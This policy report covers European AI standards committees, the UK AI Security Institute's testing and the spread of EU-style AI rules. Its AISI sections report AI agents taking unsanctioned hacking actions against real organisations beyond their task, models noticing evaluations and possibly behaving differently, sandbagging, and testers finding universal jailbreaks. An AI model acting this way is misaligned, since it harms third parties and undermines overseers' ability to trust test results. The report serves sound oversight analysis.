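A small country has the most influence in the working groups, where one well-prepared expert can supply a paragraph that nobody else has had time to write. At the vote, a country can only accept or reject the whole text. Luxembourg's national AI committee had 28 delegates in July 2026, with access to both European and international work, according to the government data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026). In Sweden, White and Larsson (2025) told colleagues at Lund University that any employee could get involved, and that the university's AI network had supported membership of the Swedish committee. They complained that academics take part far too little. Britain is outside the EU, but its standards body, BSI, invited the public to comment on a JTC 21 proposal, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

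A company's employee also applies through a national body and joins the working groups. Large companies have an advantage because they can pay several people to attend meetings for years.

Civil-society groups can also send experts, and the EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. Small Business Standards has the strongest position of the four because it chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives on average €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work in all fields, including AI. It runs JTC 21's group on inclusiveness, which helps produce ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), one of the few public sources on the committees' work. Only the national bodies have a final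 vote, so all these groups have to persuade them.

### The argument over company experts

In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published a report on who sits on JTC 21. It identified 143 members, of whom 55%, or about 79, came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%, according to the group's questions to the Commission, which are reproduced in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, concluded in its *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) that "Big Tech is effectively setting its own rules for AI standards."

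The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman cites a survey that seems to contradict this. JTC 21 sent its experts a questionnaire in March 2025, and civil-society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the respondents. Both figures could be right, because Corporate Europe Observatory counts a consultant with the companies, while the same person might tick "independent" on a form. People who answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness may also differ from those who ignore it. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy, because the survey results are on a closed platform. The platform's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, so a Microsoft employee appointed by the German body would appear only as a German expert.

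These percentages don't separate American companies from European ones either. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes an Oracle executive boasting of the company's place at the forefront of AI standardisation, and *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, lists Microsoft, Amazon and China's Huawei among the participants. These sources show that American firms help write European standards, but not that they dominate the drafting. A head count couldn't show that, because three people who write every week may have more influence than thirty who attend twice a year.

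The Commission defends the companies' presence on the grounds that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical knowledge that industry has, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. The campaigners had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answers that such rules would exclude every AI provider from JTC 21.

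This is a good argument for letting companies take part, but a poor one for concealing who participants work for. The committee's code of conduct bars participants who use what they learn there from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent, and CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential. The Commission says that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of the two organisations, which sell standards. So if a clause turns out to be weak, the public cannot find out who wanted it that way.

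The Ombudsman closed the campaigners' complaint on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Earlier that year, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) had pointed to a gap in the law. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards but hasn't decided whether this extends to minutes and lists of participants.

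### One requirement, from legal phrase to test

The secrecy matters because the committee decides more than engineering details, as an example with an invented test shows.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. JTC 21 is drafting a standard on bias, prEN 18283. Suppose its experts want a test for software that shortlists job applicants. They decide to run the software on 2,000 old applications, half from men and half from women. The managers who originally handled the applications had judged 500 of the men and 300 of the women qualified.

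| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, according to past managers | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 400 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Other applicants shortlisted | 50 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| Total shortlisted | 450 (45%) | 310 (31%) |

One expert proposes that the shortlisting rate for women "shall be at least 80% of the rate for men." The software fails because it shortlists 31% of women and 45% of men, which puts the women's rate at about 69% of the men's. It would have to shortlist 50 more women to pass. Another expert proposes comparing only qualified applicants. The software passes this test because it shortlists 80% of both qualified women and qualified men.

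Both clauses are precise, and any laboratory could repeat the test. But the first doesn't take qualifications into account, and the second relies on the old managers' opinion of who was qualified, which may be where the discrimination happened. Someone also has to choose the 80% figure. The words "appropriate measures" don't determine any of these choices, and a company with a product to sell has an obvious preference among them.

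The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes this harder to avoid. A standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices and must contain reproducible tests, which pushes the experts towards exact numbers. It is also supposed to avoid interpreting the law, but setting an exact number for "appropriate" does interpret the law. A vaguer standard would leave more judgement to regulators and courts, but it would give companies less certainty and be harder to test.

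### The international committee

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international counterpart of JTC 21. It is the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. Each participating country has one vote, so the United States and China together have two. Small countries can therefore block a text if enough of them agree, though writing one still takes specialists. According to Portail Qualité, by July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was developing 35.

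European committees prefer to use international standards where they can. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, a European standard can refer to an international one or adopt it whole. Many subjects appear on both the European and international committees' lists, as the data sheet's entries for July 2026 show.

| Subject | European text | International text |
|---|---|---|
| Management systems | EN 18286, published 2026 | ISO/IEC 42001, published 2023 |
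| Logging | prEN 18229-1, draft | ISO/IEC 24970, draft |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2, draft | ISO/IEC 12792, published 2025 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3, draft | ISO/IEC 42105, draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283, draft | ISO/IEC TS 12791, published 2024 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284, draft | ISO/IEC 5259 series, published |

The first row is the best-documented case of Europe declining an international text. ISO/IEC 42001 helps organisations manage their AI through policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. ISO management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability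 and severity of harm. Software that rejects older applicants might therefore be a small risk to its maker, if nobody sues, but a serious one to the applicants. Because of these differences, JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 as a separate standard.

Europe can also influence SC 42, mostly through individual experts. The EU's StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts who work in international standards bodies on AI and other digital subjects. That averages less than €8,000 each, which would pay for travel but not for full-time work. A European draft can become an international one if these experts propose it and enough countries support it.

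SC 42's work is also more relevant to frontier models than JTC 21's. It is drafting guidance on the risks of generative AI, a series on testing, and a standard for the data that an AI incident report should contain. The incident standard could be useful to the United States and China, which have agreed on an incident channel but have not publicly agreed on what counts as an incident. Because California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards, an SC 42 document could also become part of an American company's safety framework without any EU decision.

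The American and Chinese governments both compete and cooperate in the standards committees. Trump's AI Action Plan aims to spread American standards abroad and criticizes Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. ANSI, the American standards institute, runs SC 42's secretariat. CEN-CENELEC reported in August 2026 that JTC 21 had strengthened its engagement with China at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Standards committees are among the few places where the United States, China and Europe still work on the same text, and neither superpower can simply impose its draft there.

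### Late standards and a postponed law

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act came more than five years after JTC 21 was founded. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October 2026. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that providers of high-risk systems who follow it will be presumed to comply with Article 17. In July the drafts on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets were still unfinished. JTC 21 had completed some other documents by then, including a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, but EN 18286 was the main one that a company could use to show compliance.

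A year earlier, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a standard could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Under this procedure, comments from the enquiry go into the next edition instead of the one about to gain legal force, so a small country or a charity that spots a bad clause during the enquiry may have to wait years for a correction. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the committee warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

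The EU's Digital Omnibus then postponed the law's high-risk rules. The deadline for listed uses, such as hiring, education and policing, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products such as toys and medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The delay was meant to allow time for harmonised standards and other support, according to a legal update on Mondaq (2026).

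The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate, but in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. A private committee's slow progress therefore helped to determine when the law would apply. Companies that dislike the rules gained time, but the novelty of the subject and the number of people who had to agree are enough to explain the delay.

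In October 2026 the Commission proposed a broader reform, described in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. It would cut the average time to write a European standard from six years to four, which is still a very long time for frontier AI. It would also give everyone free access to standards made under EU law and require standards bodies to ensure that civil society and small firms can take part. Parliament and the member states have yet to approve it.

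### Why the Code of Practice is not a standard

As of mid-2026, JTC 21 had no harmonised standard for developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. Until such a standard exists, the AI Act lets these developers rely on the Code of Practice, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

A developer might run an uplift study with 40 novices and conclude that its model adds little to the danger of biological weapons, while the AI Office thinks 40 is too few. If a harmonised standard required at least 30, the developer would be presumed to comply with the law, and the AI Office would have to show why the study nonetheless fell short. The Code creates no such presumption, so the two sides would have to argue about whether a study of 40 people meets the state of the art. Having signed the Code wouldn't settle that question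 in the developer's favour.

Companies lose some certainty this way, but the AI Office can expect larger or better studies as methods improve, without waiting for a committee to revise a number. The Code was also much faster to write, taking nine months.

National bodies would vote on a harmonised standard for frontier models, so Luxembourg or Sweden could influence a test that OpenAI has to pass, which they can do only indirectly through the Code. American developers, who know more than anyone else about how to run such tests, would also have seats in the working groups. The October proposal might allow a quicker route, since it would let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Until a standard exists, the institutions that already test frontier models will have the most practical influence over how to test them.

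## What government testing institutes can influence

The committees writing Europe's AI standards have not yet covered frontier models, but several governments already test these models. They can do so without a new law, as long as they have access to the models and people who know what to look for.

As with uplift studies, the design of a test partly determines what counts as safe. Suppose an agent can break into a practice network on one attempt in five. A tester who allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate, while a tester who allows ten has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one break-in and may call the same model dangerous. If other governments copy the second method, they also adopt a stricter idea of safety, perhaps without debating it.

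The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023, has taken this approach furthest. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since created similar bodies, often with British help.

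### What the British institute tests

Developers give AISI access to models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. For example, Anthropic supplied unreleased versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which AISI tested to see whether they would sabotage AI safety research. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute examines the systems' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and how easily a determined user can get around their safeguards.

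AISI spent five months building a simulated company network to test models' hacking ability, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The test therefore affected official advice to British businesses but required nothing further from OpenAI.

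AISI also publishes results that developers might prefer to keep private. In September 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* that the model attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI ran the tests before the model's public release, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The results don't show how often the public version would do the same, but they let outsiders compare three models under the same conditions, which a company's own report may not do.

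### Nineteen unsanctioned actions, and what changed afterwards

AISI's most widely reported finding came from an accident. In July 2026 it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

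These rates don't describe ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters and deliberately left the internet open. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. AISI found no real-world harm from the runs, partly because a volunteer maintaining a software project rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted.

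AISI then stopped giving agents internet access by default in hacking tests. Staff now have to justify it, and AISI is building monitoring that can stop an agent during a run. The Commission could use published practices like these as a benchmark for judging whether OpenAI and Anthropic took enough care in their own tests.

Anthropic changed its practices too. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it described better containment and monitoring and new practices for outside evaluators. But it would probably have made many of these changes anyway, because on 30 July, five days before AISI published its findings, it had disclosed three break-ins by Claude models.

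The evidence on safeguards is broader, but it is no easier to tell how much testing institutes contributed to the improvements. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours (UK government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Skilled testers plausibly contributed to this increase by attacking the safeguards and reporting the weaknesses they found. However, developers also had their own reasons to fix those weaknesses, and AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

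### When a model suspects a test

On 2 December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of unreleased models. In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings. This doesn't mean the model was convinced it was being evaluated, or that it behaved better as a result. Anthropic had reported about 29% for the earlier Mythos Preview, but on different material, so the two figures can't establish a trend.

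A model may behave well only when it suspects a test, which would mislead anyone who relies on test results. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test runs, the tester should expect about 12 failures, a rate of 1.2%. Customers whose ordinary work arouses no suspicion would face a rate of 5%, about four times as high. The tester could count only the other 40 runs, but those would contain about two failures, too few to measure the rate well. Collecting 1,000 runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test would take about 25,000 runs in total.

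Tests of ability have a related weakness. Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that models might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous skills (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but when a model fails, the tester has to consider whether it was trying.

Bad results therefore remain more informative than good ones, though a developer might dismiss even a bad result by arguing that the model thought no real people would be harmed. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,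 that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If other testers adopt this advice, a government institute will have helped decide what counts as a failure.

Governments can't rely as much on a clean test result before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-release tests are still necessary but that control should depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. That would be awkward for countries without a frontier developer, because a testing institute can get access to a model for a few weeks, but the developer holds most of the data on how customers use it. Governments would need continuing access to that data, and a company may be slower to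 grant it than to allow a pre-release test.

### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped "safety" from the name after a meeting in San Diego in 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The UK is coordinating the network in 2026.

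Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began by testing the same models together. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran ordinary tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The network records that they met weekly to compare settings, such as how random and how long the answers could be. They also used two testing platforms to see how well the two could work together.

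Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, a question that an English-speaking developer could easily neglect. Canada, South Korea, the EU, France, Kenya and Australia also took part, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a later joint test of agents, also led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Canada took part again.

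In February 2026 the network agreed on eight points about method, which are listed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should choose between measuring a model at its best and measuring it as customers will use it. They should also report their uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. None of the points sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back.

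The network's members left some questions open, and individual institutes have since proposed answers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a complete product, including the tools and data around the model. Canada's argued for being as open as possible about purpose and method while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard. France's advised evaluators with little money to ask first which results would change a decision. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises these papers and a July meeting in Seoul that coincided with the network's first best-practice document.

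That document is for independent evaluators, whom the EU's Code of Practice generally requires developers to bring in before release. If those evaluators follow it, Singapore and Canada will have helped shape the tests that OpenAI uses to comply with the Code. Institutes can also influence testing through the software they release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes, and evaluators in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing framework. A laboratory that uses Inspect doesn't have to adopt AISI's judgements, but it will find AISI's tests the easiest to run.

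### Access that others can withdraw

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September it disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

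The Trump administration then reversed its decision, and access returned after 17 days, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change and said a summit with King Charles had helped secure it. Few countries have that kind of diplomatic help. Narayan warned that anyone who depends on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

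The EU's access to models was also uneven. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the EU access to a new model, while Anthropic had not yet discussed sharing its own. The Commission has been able to demand access since August, but its testing facilities aren't ready yet. It has some experience from the network's joint test of agents, where the AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)).

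Open-weight models are easier, since an institute in Nairobi or Ottawa can download one without asking. But by then nobody can recall it.

AISI can't stop a release, even when it has good access to the model. The same is true of almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues surveyed. They found that middle powers were mostly building the capacity to observe models, without imposing duties on the companies that make them.

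Britain is trying to turn this expertise into agreed rules. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. He wants governments to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). The budget added £500 million for testing, cyber defence and protecting public services. Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year, so it can keep the subject on the agenda. But the standards would have little effect on most frontier developers unless the United States accepted them.

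### Whether companies tell a tester more than a regulator

Supporters of the British model can argue that voluntary access gets more honest answers. A company that expects a fine has reason to let its lawyers answer each question as narrowly as possible. An engineer may speak more freely to a tester who can't punish the company and may help fix the problem. AISI describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off developers' filters, and it has had access to models that months of diplomacy could not have guaranteed anyone else. Its reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra also suggest that relying on companies' goodwill hasn't stopped it from publishing unfavorable findings.

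The Commission can now demand much of the same access, including to versions without safeguards, but it can't force a company's engineers to volunteer concerns it hasn't asked about. However, such candour is most useful when a company has something to hide, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to stop cooperating. A regulator can fine a company that does so, but a voluntary tester has no way to make it continue.

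The two approaches might work best together, with voluntary testing as the norm and compulsion only for companies that refuse. They could also interfere with each other. If the Commission's planned proceedings punish OpenAI and Anthropic mainly for break-ins they reported themselves, other developers may disclose less to both AISI and Brussels. A case that focused on poor containment and gave credit for prompt reporting would do less damage.

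## Do other countries copy the EU's rules?

Almost no other government has given itself powers like the Commission's, which would let it require developers to test their models instead of asking for access. Several countries have followed the EU in drafting special duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, but hardly any have copied its rules for general-purpose models. South Korea has come closest, with a law that took effect in January 2026, though it has suspended the fines for at least a year.

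When other countries copy EU rules, which is called the de jure Brussels effect, they also influence which models developers build. Each country that adopts a European rule gives developers less reason to build a separate version for Europe, because fewer customers can lawfully buy a version that does not follow the rule.

### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

The most detailed comparison is the one by Schwab and colleagues, which covers documents published up to 30 July 2026. Their sample consists of the EU and nineteen countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas:

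- **Systemic risk assessment**: who has to look for risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause comparably serious harm.
- **Evaluation and verification**: who has to test a model, or check what its developer says about it.
- **Prohibitions and monitoring**: what the rules forbid, and who watches for breaches.
- **Serious incident reporting**: who has to tell whom after a serious harm.

They recorded an area as a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched every type of official source and an outside expert had reviewed the results without naming another document. This distinguishes countries that have no rule from those that nobody checked. South Africa has no provision in any of the four areas, and it withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

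Sixteen jurisdictions act in at least three areas (fifteen in the paper's conclusion, which excludes subnational units such as New South Wales). But only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are binding. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

The drop is steepest for evaluation. Of 136 provisions, six are binding, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The paper is inconsistent about the South Korean provision. Its abstract says that nobody outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer, while its detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's law as one. That article directs companies to try to have high-impact AI verified or certified in advance, so the abstract is probably closer to what a developer has to do.

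The survey is a working paper, and it counts provisions without measuring their effects, so a section of a strict statute counts the same as a section of a vague guideline. Schwab and colleagues also warn that they based their categories partly on the AI Act, which raises the EU's score. They looked only for rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so a country that copied the EU's rules on hiring software might appear to have almost no AI rules. For Peru, which CEPA named as the main exception to the general reluctance to copy the EU, the survey lists little besides a criminal statute.

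### What has travelled

According to the survey, other jurisdictions have adopted the EU's high-risk category, but none has adopted its general-purpose category by name. The most likely reason is that rules on high-risk uses apply to organizations a national regulator already supervises, such as banks and hospitals, while rules on general-purpose models apply to companies in California that the regulator may never have dealt with. Nearly four in five of the 144 institutions in the survey existed before they took on AI, and they mostly regulate the same organizations as before.

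Lawmakers show the same preference in their definitions. Of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 27 define generative AI, which a drafter can describe by listing what it produces, and only eight define general-purpose AI. Only the EU and South Korea use a model's measured scale or an official designation to decide whether their rules cover it.

Governments have written quite different rules even for dangers they all worry about. On loss of control, Emirati ethics documents state that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks its agencies about kill switches and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions, and the EU's Code directs developers not to proceed if the risk is too high. No two of the four share a threshold, which suggests little copying.

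A country can also rely on the EU's rules without copying them. Switzerland has almost no rules of its own on general-purpose AI, and an expert who reviewed the survey's findings said this was because the country relies on the AI Act's effect outside the EU.

Other countries have copied the EU's rules on how AI is used, which matter less for frontier models than its rules for model developers. A Brazilian rule on credit scoring, for example, may change how a bank in São Paulo uses an American model, but it doesn't require the developer to filter its training data or test for biological risks.

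### South Korea's law

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024, four months after the EU's AI Act became law, and took effect on 22 January 2026. South Korea was the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to adopt a comprehensive AI law (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). The act has separate rules for "high-impact" and "high-performance" AI, and according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, one system can fall under both.

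The high-impact category closely resembles the EU's high-risk one. It covers ten fields, including health care, hiring, lending, transport and criminal investigation. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), companies must explain the system's results in a meaningful way, write a plan to protect users, provide for human oversight and document what they have done. They must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

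South Korea's high-performance category is the counterpart of the EU's systemic-risk models, but it is much narrower. According to the US International Trade Administration, a model qualifies only if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and could have a broad impact on fundamental rights. The EU presumes systemic risk based on training computation alone, and its threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Mistral's Large 4 probably crosses that threshold but would fall outside the Korean category. The Korean computation threshold matches California's and the one in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so South Korea seems to have followed the United States on this point.

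Developers above the threshold have to identify, assess and reduce risks. But the act does not name any catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control. Schwab and colleagues also found no channel in it for reporting serious incidents. A draft notice for high-performance AI, out for consultation in the summer, may fill part of that gap.

South Korea's penalties are far smaller than the EU's. A company that fails to label AI-generated content could be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,400, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million, several hundred times as much.

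Even these fines are on hold, because the government announced a grace period of at least one year. Yoo says it covers investigations as well as fines, and the legal publisher Chambers adds that officials would make exceptions only in unusual circumstances. But AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* reports that the ministry can still inspect companies and order them to correct a breach. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government set out to neutralise its own law, and quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium."

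Companies have hardly tested the law so far. By September the ministry had received only about ten requests to confirm whether a system was high-impact, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026), and it was revising its guidelines, with a target of January 2027. The law's scope is still unclear in places. In 김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gives the example of a bank that builds its own software to screen loan applicants. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so owes them nothing under the act.

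South Korea's government does not want to add many AI rules. On 6 November its AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties rather than extend them, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Members of parliament, however, proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year parliament.

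One of those bills shows why similar text is weak evidence of copying. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes a proposal by the lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo under which developers would mark AI output in machine-readable form, and companies offering a service would label it for people. EU law divides these tasks in much the same way. Ahn may have borrowed the idea, but a drafter who had never read the AI Act could have reached it too, since the developer is best placed to put a hidden mark in a file.

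South Korea could also become a model in its own right. Frederico Costa, who runs AI policy for Amazon's cloud business in the Asia-Pacific region, said he often mentions it to governments drafting rules because it spent the first year on guidance instead of punishment (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). Amazon has an interest in promoting this approach, but if other governments take its advice, they will copy a version of AI regulation that places very little burden on frontier developers.

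### Japan and the Hiroshima Process

In May 2025, Japan passed a law to promote AI research and use. The law sets no fines. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law.

Japanese officials can influence companies without passing a law. An expert the team interviewed said that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A 2026 guideline on government purchasing requires checks on generative AI before release and after each major update. It binds only companies that want to sell to the state, but for them it works much like a law. Something similar happened in Chile, where shopping sites began to disclose that their chatbots were AI after the consumer agency merely recommended it.

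Japan's main international contribution is the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey belong to the group of countries that support it. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a voluntary reporting scheme for it. Developers answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk and the OECD publishes the answers, but there is no fine for a poor answer or for not taking part.

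The G7 agreed on special expectations for the most advanced AI systems before the EU's AI Act became law, which makes it harder to tell whether a country that adopts such rules now is following the G7, the EU or both.

### Four unfinished bills

Bills in Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile, none of which is law, come closest to the EU in ambition. Schwab and colleagues count them as the only texts outside the EU that would together place binding duties on developers to assess risks, evaluate models and report incidents.

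| Country | Bill | Features | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | PL 2338/2023 | Risk categories; payment for copyrighted training material | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; in a committee of the lower house in November 2026 |
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 | An AI commissioner with enforcement powers; accredited auditors | In committee in July 2026 |
| Nigeria | National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025 | Accredited auditors; a yearly government report on compliance | In committee in July 2026 |
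| Chile | AI bill of 2024 | Compulsory evaluation for developers and for companies using AI | In the legislature in July 2026, without the new government's support |

Chile provides the clearest evidence of copying. One of the two Chilean experts in the survey said the government's revised text was closely modelled on the AI Act. The same expert recalled that academics, companies and civil-society groups all opposed the text at the public hearings. Both experts expected it to advance no further in its present form.

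Brazil's bill is the most likely to matter to developers because of the size of Brazil's market. The law firm Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026) describes it as part of a trend towards regulation by level of risk, which is also the EU's approach. The bill goes further than the EU on copyright. Like the AI Act, it would make developers publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used. It would also make them pay for that material, though only where the rights holder is based in Brazil or in a country that protects Brazilians equally, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

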